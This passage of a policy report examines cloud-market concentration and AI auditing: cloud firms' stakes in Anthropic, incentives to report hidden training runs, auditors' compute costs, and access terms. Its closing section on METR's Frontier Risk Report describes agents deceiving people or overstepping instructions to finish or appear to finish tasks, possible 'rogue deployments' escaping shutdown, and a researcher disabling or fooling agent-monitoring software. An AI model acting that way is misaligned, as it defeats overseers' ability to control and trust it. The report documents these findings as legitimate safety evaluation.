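The November 2026 rule deals with this by applying to covered chips wherever the data centre is. Morrison Foerster points out that it covers American chips even after a manufacturer has built them into a foreign-made server. A Chinese company that leaves AWS for a provider in another country is still within the rule's scope if that provider uses covered chips. It can escape the rule by using Huawei's chips or by finding a provider willing to break American law. The US can regulate so many data centres because most of the world's best AI chips depend on American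 technology, and it could still do so if a thousand firms rented out those chips.

The same method would be harder to use for safety. A government can refuse chips to a data centre that serves a Chinese military supplier, but it would be unlikely to ban exports to every data centre whose customers had skipped an audit unless other governments agreed on what an adequate audit was. No international body for compute controls exists, but Egan and Heim suggested one modelled on the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards for the checks banks make on customers and publishes a list of countries that fail to meet them.

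Other governments have mostly not required cloud providers to report large training runs. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, and it requires the developer to notify the European Commission. The cloud provider has no matching duty, so the Commission relies on developers to come forward. In 2023, UK officials were considering how to use measurements of compute, and Egan and Heim expected the country to be especially sensitive to the burden of a know-your-customer scheme. The UK does not seem to have adopted one. China has long required many online services to verify their users' real identities, but it did so to control the internet in general, not to identify large training runs.

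## Can a cloud firm police a developer it part-owns or competes with?

Amazon and Google rent computing to Anthropic, own shares in it and sell models that compete with it. A provider with such ties can still give an auditor useful evidence, but some kinds are more useful than others. The provider would struggle to falsify its own bills, but it could easily accept a weak explanation for an odd-looking training run.

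### What the FTC found

In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust and consumer law, ordered five companies to provide information about three partnerships: Microsoft–OpenAI, Amazon–Anthropic and Google–Anthropic. It used section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it demand information from companies for a study. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) presents the findings of the FTC's technology staff, based on internal documents submitted up to September 2024. The staff removed or pooled confidential details, so the report often attributes a term to "at least one" partnership without naming it.

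According to public reports collected by the staff, Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, while Amazon had put $8 billion into Anthropic and Google $2.55 billion. In return, the cloud firms received shares or rights to profits, a cut of some revenue, and a promise that the developers would spend a large part of the money with them. Anthropic committed at least $4 billion to Amazon and at least $3 billion to Google. The staff called this "circular spending" and thought it might be a way for cloud firms to limit their losses. One cloud firm noted internally that if its partner defaulted, it could resell the capacity or use it itself.

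Some partnerships also gave the cloud firm a degree of influence. At least one entitled it to advance notice of important decisions. Microsoft had an observer on OpenAI's board until 2024, and one person sat on both companies' boards for more than three years. In at least one case, the developer could not release a new model through its own service before offering it on its partner's cloud.

The most important finding for auditors is that the cloud firms learned more about their partners than an ordinary provider would, since an ordinary provider doesn't look at its customers' code or data. Several of these partnerships gave the cloud firm access to core technology, including model specifications, development methods and the processes for testing and deploying models. At least one let the companies place engineers in each other's teams. One cloud firm saw weekly revenue figures, and one planned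 to train its own models on its partner's outputs. The provider that could tell an auditor most about a developer may therefore also have the most to gain or lose by doing so.

The staff were concerned that cloud firms might favour their partners when computing is scarce, that developers might find it hard to leave, and that cloud firms might use what they learn to build competing products. These concerns are all about competition, and the study contains little on how a cloud firm would treat evidence that its partner had broken a safety rule.

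Two Republican commissioners supported publishing the study but dissented from its section on future implications, each in a *Concurring and Dissenting Statement*. Ferguson (2025) argued that a quick look at three partnerships couldn't support broad conclusions, and advised readers to skip that section or read it "with tremendous skepticism". Holyoak (2025) shared his concerns but thought the study left no doubt that the three cloud firms play a significant part in shaping AI markets. The dissent is fair, since the staff had excluded effects on competition from the study's scope. But neither commissioner disputed the facts about shares, spending and shared information, and those facts are enough to establish a conflict of interest.

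### What the cloud firms own now

When Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, Amazon held 14.6% of it and Google 13.4%, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*. The stakes were worth about $161 billion and $147 billion at the offer price. Amazon also has notes that it can convert into more shares while its stake is at or below 12%. If it could convert them all, it would own 23.6%.

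Neither company can vote its shares. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company formed by the founders has 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust whose members have no financial interest in Anthropic elects most of the board. Amazon therefore can't use its shares to direct Anthropic. But those shares would still lose value in a scandal, so Amazon has a reason to protect Anthropic.

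The cloud firms also sell Anthropic's models. From January to September 2026, sales of Claude through Amazon, Google and Microsoft made up about 44% of Anthropic's revenue, up from 11% in 2023, and the cloud firm keeps a fee on each sale. A cloud firm whose report to a regulator delayed a new Claude model would lose some of those fees. Lichtenberg quotes Anthropic's warning that these relationships create conflicts of interest that are "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate". Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC when it began its study, told Axios that the cloud firms' stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators.

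Some suppliers also lend to their customers. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes contracts filed with Anthropic's prospectus, which show that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. Broadcom leases chips to Anthropic and accepts interest-bearing notes instead of cash rent. Anthropic needs computing to earn the revenue that unlocks Google's money, and it buys much of that computing from Google. Anthropic redacted the revenue targets, so outsiders can't tell how close it is to missing one. In November 2026 the Bank of England called AI financing "circular and opaque". The Bank was worried about financial stability, but a supplier that has lent a customer billions also has a reason not to report anything that might stop the customer from repaying.

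Microsoft, an investor in OpenAI and once its exclusive cloud provider, has since bought shares in Anthropic. It has therefore invested in both of the large frontier developers that rent their computing power.

### The case for expecting collusion

Heim and colleagues warned in 2024 that when a provider and a developer are the same firm or close partners, they have "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting", because both profit from rapid progress in AI.

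To protect privacy, Heim and colleagues suggest that providers could report to the government only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. But a provider that owns a seventh of the developer could collude with it without any secret agreement, simply by being slow to become suspicious, and bad faith would be very hard to prove afterwards. Requiring providers to report the same few figures for every very large customer, such as chip counts and hours, would reveal more about innocent customers but leave providers much less discretion.

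Heim and colleagues propose extra outside scrutiny and a whistleblower scheme for linked firms. They also want spot checks on providers in general, and suggest a registry of chip sales to help officials check how much capacity a provider has. In the longer term, they favour rules, perhaps backed by licences, to keep providers sufficiently independent of their customers, and antitrust limits on the closest partnerships.

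The whistleblower scheme seems particularly well suited to this problem. A large hidden training run would need many engineers at the developer to keep quiet, and probably some at the provider. Their employers may gain from silence, but one engineer who disagrees is enough to expose the run. The scheme would help less with a provider that never looked closely, because its staff would have nothing to disclose.

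### What would a report cost the provider?

Suppose a cloud firm has revenue of $100 billion a year, $10 billion of it from one developer. The cloud firm notices a large training run that the developer has not disclosed.

Suppose that if the provider reports the run, there is a 50% chance that the developer takes its business elsewhere, leaving the chips idle for six months before the provider rents them to another customer at the same price. The provider would lose $5 billion of revenue if the developer left, so its expected loss from reporting is $2.5 billion. That is far less than a year's payments, because other customers want the chips. The expected loss would be larger if there were a glut of chips.

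If the provider says nothing, it loses nothing unless somebody finds out. When that happens, it faces the same expected loss as if it had reported the run, plus a penalty for the concealment, which includes fines, lawsuits and lost trust. Call the expected cost of reporting L, the penalty F and the chance of discovery d. Reporting is the cheaper choice if

L < d × (L + F), or equivalently F > L × (1 − d) ÷ d.

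With a 20% chance of discovery, the penalty has to be more than four times L, which is $10 billion.

Suppose that the provider also owns 14% of the developer, which investors value at $1 trillion. If news of the hidden run reduced that value by 10%, the provider would lose another $14 billion, raising L to $16.5 billion.

| Provider's ties to the developer | Expected cost of reporting | Penalty needed if the chance of discovery is 20% | Penalty needed if it is 80% |
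|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier only | $2.5 billion | $10 billion | $0.6 billion |
| Supplier with a 14% stake | $16.5 billion | $66 billion | $4.1 billion |

A regulator is unlikely to impose a $66 billion penalty for one false report. Improving the odds of detecting false reports is much more promising, and independent auditors could help by comparing the provider's figures with the developer's own logs. Governments that oversee developers through cloud firms may therefore need independent auditors at least as much as the auditors need the cloud firms' records.

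The numbers above are invented, but Amazon's shares in Anthropic also seem to matter more to it than the rent Anthropic pays. At the offer price, a 10% fall in Anthropic's shares would cost Amazon about $16 billion. Anthropic's minimum payments to Amazon average about $11 billion a year until 2036. Anthropic can't easily punish Amazon for an unwelcome report by leaving, since it would still owe that minimum, but it could refuse to buy more or turn to other suppliers when the contract ends.

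Concentration has mixed effects on these incentives. Losing a developer hurts a hyperscaler with thousands of customers less than it hurts a small cloud firm that gets half its revenue from that developer. On that count, a few large providers should police developers better than many small ones would. But the very few companies that can afford to buy a seventh of Anthropic are mostly those same large providers. In the example, the stake adds more than five times as much to the cost of reporting as the lost rent does.

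### Reasons to report honestly

Cloud firms also have good reasons to tell the truth. They sell to banks, hospitals and governments, and a provider that lied to a regulator for one customer would give the others reason to doubt its assurances about security. But some customers might avoid a firm known for volunteering information about them, so concern for reputation probably encourages honesty most when the law requires every provider to report.

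In the US it is a crime to knowingly make a false statement to the federal government on a matter within its authority. That should deter a provider from inventing figures, but it does much less to deter carelessness, because prosecutors would have to show that the provider knew the statement was false.

Cloud firms act against their own customers when the law is clear. Heim and colleagues note that some jurisdictions require providers to detect and report child sexual abuse material, and that in 2022 the US government ordered Microsoft to give it access to more than 42,000 accounts under a foreign intelligence law. These examples are weak evidence of how Amazon would treat Anthropic, because a typical account holder brings in very little revenue and isn't part-owned by Microsoft.

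There is also no track record with frontier developers. The US has no rule in force that requires a cloud firm to report an American developer's large training runs, so no provider has had to choose between such a duty and its investment. The FTC study gives some evidence of what partners tell each other, but predictions of what they would tell a regulator about each other still rest mostly on their incentives.

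A provider's records of how many chips a customer used, and for how long, are also much harder to falsify than its records of what the chips were used for. The provider bills the customer from the chip and hour figures, and its financial auditors examine accounts based on those bills. To give a safety auditor false totals, it would have to falsify the bills too or keep a second set of records. Classifying a job as training or something else depends more on interpretation, and a provider could slant its classification without changing any invoices. An auditor with limited time should therefore check a part-owner's workload classifications before its chip counts.

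### When the provider sells a rival model

A cloud provider with its own AI models may want a regulator to investigate a competitor. The FTC found that one cloud firm saw its partnership with an AI developer as a "bridge" until its own model was competitive.

Google has a reason to shield Anthropic because it owns part of the company, but it also has a reason to expose Anthropic's problems because Gemini competes with Claude. Google owns 13.4% of Anthropic, so it loses about 13 cents when Anthropic loses a dollar of value. Since it owns all of Gemini, it would come out ahead if customers leaving Claude added more than 13 cents to Gemini's value for every dollar Anthropic lost, not counting the rent and marketplace fees Google would lose. That seems quite possible, since the two companies sell to many of the same businesses. Amazon would need to gain about 15 cents through its own models,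 which are further from the frontier, so it probably has more reason to protect Anthropic.

A cloud firm's report on a competing developer could be both accurate and partisan. The rivalry gives the firm a reason to search harder for violations, but also makes it more likely to call an innocent computing job suspicious.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 large computing jobs are hidden training runs. A part-owner reports 30 of the hidden runs and, by mistake, 9 of the 900 innocent jobs. A rival reports 95 of the hidden runs and 180 of the innocent jobs.

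| Provider | Jobs it reports | Reports that are correct | Hidden runs it misses | Chance that an unreported job is a hidden run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part-owner | 39 | 77% | 70 | 7.3% |
| Rival | 275 | 35% | 5 | 0.7% |

With these invented figures, an accusation from a cloud firm that part-owns the developer is more credible than one from a rival, because the part-owner is acting against its own interest. If the cloud firm reports nothing, that is more reassuring when the firm is a rival, because a rival would have spoken up if it had found anything.

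Which provider is more useful depends on what happens after a report. If a report automatically suspended the developer's computing, the rival would disrupt 180 innocent jobs, and giving it that power would be dangerous. If an independent auditor investigated each report first, the rival would be the better source, because it would lead the auditor to 95 hidden runs instead of 30. The auditor would waste time on false alarms, but a provider can't gain as much from a false accusation when the auditor checks it.

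An auditor who asks a rival for help may also reveal sensitive information to it. If the auditor asks Google about one week of unusual activity on Anthropic's chips, Google learns that something interesting may have happened that week. The auditor can avoid this by asking every supplier the same questions about the whole period.

When a developer rents from both a part-owner and a rival, the two providers' biases mostly can't cancel out, because each provider sees only its own machines.

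## Where do auditors get their computing power, and does concentration make it dearer?

Auditors use the developer's chips for most work on closed models, so cloud prices affect them less than the dependence hypothesis suggests. Cloud prices matter more when an auditor tests a model whose weights anyone can download, but dozens of companies rent out suitable chips.

### Whose chips run the model

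When an auditor tests a closed model through an API, the developer's machines do the heavy computation, and the developer normally charges per token. The auditor also needs some ordinary servers, for instance to host the isolated computer on which an AI agent attempts a task. METR has built software called Hawk to run such tests at large scale in the cloud and, according to its *Progress Report* (2026), has released it for others to use, including at least one government unit.

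The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights. An auditor can download them, but then has to find chips to run them on or pay a company that hosts the model. METR has evaluated at least two such models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking, according to its *Progress Report* (2025).

White-box work on a closed model usually takes place on the developer's systems, because the developer has good reason to keep its weights in-house. Embedded assessments also rely on the developer's equipment. For example, six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices on machines Anthropic supplies, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

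| Audit work | Whose chips run the model | What the auditor has to pay for | Can it choose another supplier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing a closed model through an API | The developer's, owned or rented | Tokens, unless they are free, and ordinary servers | Rarely |
| Testing an open-weight model | The auditor's, owned or rented | Chip-hours, storage and data transfer | Yes |
| White-box work on a closed model | The developer's, owned or rented | Mainly staff time | No |

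Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell access to Claude, so an auditor could buy it from one of them. Anthropic might then find it harder to tell which questions came from an auditor. But the cloud firms sell released versions with the usual safeguards, and auditors often want to test unreleased versions or versions without safeguards.

### METR's tokens and money

METR is unusually open about who supplies it. It says that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given it access and free tokens, and that it has not accepted funding from AI companies. It uses the tokens for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations.

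These tokens can be worth a lot. In March 2026, someone stole one of METR's API keys and used about $600,000 worth of credits in three weeks (METR, 2026). A developer had given METR the credits for free. METR was slow to notice the theft, partly because its own work uses so many tokens and partly because it wasn't paying for them. At the thief's rate, a year's use would cost about $10 million. METR doesn't say how much it uses itself, but if that was enough to help hide the theft, it could easily cost millions of dollars a year at full price.

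Free tokens for testing the donor's own model seem fairly harmless. Building inspectors don't pay to enter the buildings they inspect, and a developer that charged for tests could discourage them by raising its prices. Free tokens for METR's other research are closer to a subsidy, since METR would otherwise have to buy them or do less research. In an earlier fundraising post, METR listed this kind of free access among its conflicting incentives.

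Under the principles in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. An evaluator arguably depends on the company if it would have to halve its experiments without the company's free tokens.

METR could probably afford to buy some of its tokens. It received about $17 million through a philanthropic initiative in 2024 (METR, *New Support Through The Audacious Project*, 2024). In August 2026 it announced about $71 million more in commitments from the previous six months (METR, *Updates*). It also now refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies, though it said in the earlier fundraising post that it would accept them within limits.

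Donors can compromise an auditor's independence too. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, argues that many groups in the AI Evaluator Forum have overlapping boards and close ties to the AI industry. Many also grew with money from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find how to do the most good. If that is right, a small circle of donors may have more influence over auditors than a few cloud firms do.

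Details are harder to find for other evaluators, including Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour. The UK government promised its AI Security Institute (AISI) priority access to national AI supercomputers when the institute was founded in 2023. University groups rely mostly on grants, donated credits and shared public machines.

### What it costs to test an agent

Testing a model used to mean asking it a fixed list of questions. An AI agent may instead work on a single task for hours, reading files and running programs, and every step uses tokens.

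*AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, lists the costs of many AI evaluations. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a Princeton-led project, spent about $40,000 to test nine models on nine benchmarks. Testing one agent on PaperBench, which asks it to replicate 20 research papers, costs about $9,500.

Many evaluations are much cheaper. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median cost of running one agent on eight of the Leaderboard's benchmarks at roughly $800. *ResearchGym* (2026), which has agents carry out AI research, estimates about $300 in API credits and $360 in chip time for its benchmark. *EarlyEval* (2026) reports a cost of more than $2,200 for running one model once through a set of programming tasks with images.

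A single test run is weak evidence, because an agent may succeed once and fail the next time. Hugging Face cites a benchmark on which an agent's score fell from 60% to 25% when it had to succeed eight times in a row. Repeating the Princeton tests eight times would cost about $320,000.

Auditors also have to decide how long an agent may keep trying. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports how this limit affected models on hacking tasks. With 2.5 million tokens per task, the best models could reliably complete tasks that take a human expert about two hours. With 50 million, they could complete tasks that take an expert about 14 hours. In one simulated attack, no model succeeded with fewer than 30 million tokens. An auditor with a small token budget could therefore conclude that a dangerous model was safe.

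Suppose an auditor gives an agent 100 tasks, tries each eight times and pays a flat $10 per million tokens. If every attempt uses its full budget, the cost is:

100 × 8 × 2.5 million tokens = 2 billion tokens, or $20,000

100 × 8 × 50 million tokens = 40 billion tokens, or $400,000

The larger sum is as much as Brundage and colleagues expect an entire AAL-1 audit to cost. Many attempts would finish early, so the actual bill would be lower, but costs on this scale help explain why evaluators value free tokens.

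Hugging Face reports that researchers can cut the cost of fixed-question tests by a factor of 100 to 200 and still rank the models in nearly the same order. The cost of testing agents falls by a factor of only 2 to 3.5. These shortcuts may also work badly for auditors, because a method that ranks agents correctly can skip the hard tasks that would reveal a dangerous ability.

Hugging Face concludes that academic groups, AI safety institutes and journalists now run into budget limits before technical ones. That is probably true of many university groups and less clearly true of a government institute. Most of their costs are for tokens, and developers set the price. More competition among cloud firms would help auditors only if it made developers' own computing cheaper and the developers passed on the saving.

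### Renting 64 chips for four weeks

Suppose an auditor wants to study the internals of an open-weight model with a trillion weights. At two bytes per weight, the model takes up two terabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the auditor needs 25 of them just to hold the model. With 64 H100s, the auditor can run two copies and have some memory left over for the work.

Renting them for four weeks comes to:

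64 chips × 24 hours × 28 days = 43,008 chip-hours

At $2 to $4 an hour, that costs about $86,000 to $172,000. The price depends heavily on the seller. The table's October prices come from EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). AWS's price comes from IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025, updated October 2026), and Google's comes from IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* (2026).

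| Price measure | Per H100-hour | Cost of the four-week rental |
|---|---|---|
| Actual neocloud transactions, October 2026 | $2.74 | $118,000 |
| Median advertised price, October 2026 | $3.53 | $152,000 |
| AWS, prepaid, October 2026 | $5.97 | $257,000 |
| Google Cloud, on demand, July 2026 | $11.06 | $476,000 |

A 20% price rise would add $17,000 to $34,000 to a rental at $2 to $4 an hour, or between 3% and 11% of what an AAL-1 audit might cost. But such an audit may need far fewer chips. If it used one eight-chip server at $2.74 an hour, the same rise would add about $2,900, or at most 1% of the audit's cost.

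The neocloud Nebius raised its on-demand prices for four Nvidia chips by 17% to 21% on 1 October 2026 (Scott, 2026, *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%*).

The choice of provider affects an auditor's costs much more than a 20% price rise would, since Google's on-demand price is about four times what neocloud customers paid. *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (Narahari, 2026) gives a similar range of about $2 to $12, though Narahari writes for Akash, which rents out chips at the cheap end. Hyperscalers' prices may include faster networks, stronger security or the freedom to stop at any time, and big customers negotiate discounts, so the gap doesn't prove that hyperscalers are abusing their position. An auditor that doesn't need the extras can avoid paying for them by renting from a neocloud.

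Some auditors may be unable to use many of the cheapest sellers, because a developer that shares confidential material could insist that the auditor keep it with a provider that holds particular security certifications. Newer chips also cost more per hour. The B200 cost $9.52 an hour in late November and the B300 $10.85, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). These chips are faster, though, so an auditor would need fewer hours.

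### Moving the data out

Egress fees are trivial for a model file. AWS has long listed a US price of 9 cents a gigabyte for modest volumes, falling in steps to 5 cents for very large ones. At 9 cents, moving the two-terabyte model out of AWS costs $180.

Moving a petabyte of logs, which is 500 times as much data, within a single month would cost about $54,000. Saving every activation of the hypothetical model used earlier to illustrate egress fees takes two megabytes per token. At that rate, an auditor would fill a petabyte with ten attempts at a task, each using 50 million tokens.

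Even then, the fee needn't stop the auditor from switching providers. Suppose it has a petabyte of logs on AWS and needs 64 chips for another four weeks. Staying would cost $257,000. Moving to a neocloud would cost $118,000 for the chips and $54,000 for the transfer, saving about $85,000 before counting the staff time needed to adapt the auditor's software. The auditor could also analyse the logs on AWS and transfer only the results.

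### Donated credits and public supercomputers

Cloud firms give away some computing for AI safety research. AISI launched a research fund called the Alignment Project in July 2025. AWS offered it up to £5 million in cloud credits, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* names Anthropic as another source of the project's compute. The fund has grown to more than £27 million, and The Alignment Project now also lists Microsoft and OpenAI among its backers.

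The fund pays for research into making AI systems behave as people intend, not for audits. But AISI also tests frontier models, including some made by its partners in the fund. The credits go to outside researchers, so they don't directly support AISI's testing. A researcher who accepted AWS credits and later audited an Amazon model, or Anthropic's Claude, would have a conflict of interest to disclose.

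Credits also buy less computing than the same sum in cash. AWS's £5 million offer was worth about $6.7 million when it was made. That would pay for the four-week rental 26 times at AWS's October 2026 price, while the same sum in cash would pay for it about 57 times at neocloud prices.

Auditors could also use public supercomputers. Isambard-AI in Bristol, part of Britain's AI Research Resource, has 5,448 Nvidia chips and could supply the 43,008 chip-hours in about eight hours. In the US, the National AI Research Resource began as a pilot in 2024 and lets researchers apply for time on public machines and for credits that companies donate. EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing programme, is open to researchers and some companies.

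These programmes suit a university group studying an open-weight model better than an auditor who has three weeks before a release. Applicants usually have to propose a project and wait for a decision, and commercial auditors may not qualify. Public computing isn't always independent of the big clouds, since Amazon, Google and Microsoft all contributed to the American pilot. Auditors also can't use a public machine for white-box work on a closed model unless the developer agrees to put the model's weights on it.

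### Price, scarcity or permission?

AI chips were scarce in 2026. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* described a rush for chips at both hyperscalers and neoclouds, and a 40% rise in H100 rental prices. Jeong (2026), in the Korean outlet iNews24, reported that H100 rental prices rose 22% in the month to early September because companies that couldn't get enough newer chips were turning to older ones.

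Long contracts probably make this worse for auditors. Anthropic has reserved capacity into the 2030s, while an auditor typically needs chips for a few weeks and has to take what is left.

Scarcity explains the price rises better than a lack of competition does. Newcomers charge less than the hyperscalers, but they have been raising prices too. If the hyperscalers' market power were driving the increases, newcomers would have good reason to keep their own prices down and take the hyperscalers' customers. EconoTimes' median advertised price came from 34 providers, so the market is far from a monopoly, although a provider that advertises a price may not have 64 connected chips available at short notice.

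Concentration may still contribute to the scarcity, because the biggest owners reserve chips for their own labs or their largest customers. An auditor then competes for chips with the companies it audits, which can pay far more.

The price of chips is unlikely to hold METR back. Its $71 million would pay for the four-week rental about 600 times at October's neocloud price. In its earlier fundraising post, METR called hiring excellent researchers and engineers its "central constraint", because AI companies want the same people and offer them very high pay. A university group would find the rental much harder to afford, since it costs nearly three times what the Princeton project spent testing nine models.

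Permission is a harder limit than computing power for auditors of closed models, because the weights aren't for sale. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, which METR could not have got by renting hardware. Permission also limits what an auditor can publish. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

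Little evidence so far therefore supports the claim that cloud concentration deprives auditors of compute. Outside groups do struggle with costs, but mostly the cost of tokens, and they can rent chips for open-weight models from many sellers. There is little evidence against the claim either, because auditors don't generally publish their cloud bills, and there seems to be no public count of audits delayed, shrunk or abandoned for lack of chips. A survey of evaluators covering both would be cheap and would resolve much of the uncertainty.

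Concentration could matter more if audits become deeper. Auditors can't easily test a model privately on the developer's own machines, so a deeper audit of Anthropic might require a large, highly secure cluster from a provider with no stake in the result. That would rule out the three largest cloud firms, which all own shares in Anthropic.

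## Who decides what an auditor may examine?

The developer mostly decides what an auditor may examine, through a private contract with each auditor. Laws and codes increasingly encourage developers to give outsiders access, but none of the main ones gives an independent auditor a right to a cloud provider's records or machines. Cloud firms could still widen auditors' access, for example by renting out secure enclaves in which an auditor can test a model without getting a copy of it.

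### Bargaining for access

A frontier AI developer has more choice of auditors than an auditor has of developers. The developer can look for an evaluator that accepts its terms, while an auditor has perhaps half a dozen developers to approach. If one refuses, no one else can give the auditor access to that developer's models. Accounting firms are less constrained, since a firm that drops one client can usually find another.

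Brundage and colleagues report that developers typically grant non-public access through custom contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. They also report that developers can substantially influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication. Influence over any of these can distort the result, even if everyone involved is honest. For example, if access starts ten days before a release, the auditor may not have time to repeat a test that produced an unexpected result.

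AI auditors have few standards to cite when they argue for more access. A financial auditor can tell a client that accounting rules require a particular document, but an AI auditor has to justify each request on its merits. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards exist yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

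In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was giving a personal view, doubts that the field is ready for audits. Cotra argues that companies do not make structured claims about risk that an outsider could confirm or refute, and that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model would try to undermine human control. If so, a legal right of access would help less than it seems to, because auditors wouldn't agree on what to look for. But they are unlikely to develop good methods without access, so the lack of methods is a poor reason to delay access.

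Access also limits what auditors can say. Under the confidentiality policy METR (2026) published in February, staff may not comment on a developer based on non-public information. They refer to unreleased models by codenames such as "playful-panda", and the policy warns them against betting on public prediction markets about subjects they may have inside knowledge of. They should not even confirm that they lack access to a model, since a listener could then work out by elimination which models they can access. These rules are sensible, because one leak could end access for every auditor, but they also mean that a METR researcher who has seen something alarming can speak about it only through a report whose terms the developer helped to negotiate.

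Auditors' bargaining position may be improving. The six companies that signed the White House accord have to hire auditors by 31 December 2026, and few organisations are qualified. A well-known evaluator can now ask for better terms, and it would embarrass a company by refusing to work with it. A company that dislikes those terms could still hire a less demanding auditor, so Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement that stop developers from choosing auditors for their lenient terms.

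### When the audited company pays

Other professions begin to doubt an auditor's independence when one client pays 15% of its fees, or 10% under a stricter limit. An auditor with equal-sized clients needs at least seven to keep each below 15%, and at least eleven to keep each below 10%. Only six companies signed the accord, so a specialist that audited only those six would fail both tests.

Audit fees may make up only a small share of a large firm's revenue. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay the consultancy Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic, and that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. Even if Anthropic paid Accenture the full $1 billion in fees, that would be $200 million a year, about 0.3% of Accenture's annual revenue of roughly $70 billion.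 But Accenture also earns money by helping businesses use Claude. In December 2025 the two companies announced a joint business group and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Anthropic's products. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter would rule out an evaluator with significant other business of this kind, however small the audit fee.

Anthropic doesn't defend the arrangement as ideal. Stanciuc reports that it said pooled or government funding would be better.

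The best evidence that it matters how auditors are paid comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories hired and paid their own auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied 473 factories. For about half of them, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had other teams recheck some of the readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories they audited then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the change in payment alone. It is also easier to recheck a smoke reading than an assessment of an AI model's risk.

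Brundage and colleagues devote an appendix to the risks of letting the audited company pay and to the alternatives. The options differ in who would control the auditor's income:

- Developers could pay into a pool from which an independent board hires and assigns auditors. This comes closest to the Gujarat system, but the developers might try to influence the board.
- A government could pay, from taxes or a levy on developers. The auditor would then depend on officials, who may want a national champion to succeed.
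- Insurers could pay, because they want to know about a risk before they cover it. So far they have little experience of pricing catastrophic AI risks.
- Philanthropists could pay, as they do for METR. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that it accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, although it does use free tokens.

Changing who pays an auditor does little to make it more independent if the developer still picks the auditor and sets the terms. METR, for example, takes no fee from Anthropic but still needs its permission for access.

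### METR's Frontier Risk Report

The most ambitious outside assessment so far is METR's Frontier Risk Report, published on 19 May 2026. Of the five US developers with the most compute, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part and xAI did not.

According to METR's June progress report, the four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information, including how their own staff used AI agents. METR could also read the models' chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. The access took some negotiating, and the law firm Neal & Leroy (2026) announced that it had advised METR on structuring the pilot and on the agreements.

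METR first wrote a private report for each company. Each company then decided which of its non-public evidence METR could disclose, but none had editorial control over the public report, according to METR's thread in backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. The companies could therefore withhold some of the evidence that readers could use to judge METR's conclusions.

In the report, METR assessed whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. METR looked at what the agents could do, whether they might try to start one, and whether anybody would stop them.

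METR tested the agents' abilities with six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure. When progress was easy to check, the agents completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They did much worse when a task required stealth or strategic judgment. On hard tasks, they routinely deceived people or overstepped their instructions to finish or appear to have finished. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power.

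A METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model to test the safeguards. With modest effort, the researcher disabled or fooled the software that watches Anthropic's agents. But the software would have caught the attempt almost immediately if it had also been able to read the researcher's notes. Current models have to write out their reasoning on hard tasks, so METR concluded that it would be very hard for them to carry out such an attack unnoticed.

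METR concluded that agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it going against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

METR examined four companies in the same period, a much broader exercise than testing one model before release. It said that its access let it set an upper limit on its estimate of the risk without the caveats that earlier projects had needed. The result was unwelcome enough to the companies to suggest that they did not dictate it.

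METR's conclusion about monitoring still draws partly on the companies' statements that they had not deliberately trained their models' reasoning to look readable. METR's summary lists tests, information from the companies and public material as its evidence, but doesn't mention records from a cloud provider. Such records could have helped show whether a company's "most capable" model really was its best, which an outsider can't easily tell. If a provider's logs showed a huge training run that matched none of the models the auditor had received, the auditor would know to ask about it.

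### How the terms have changed since May

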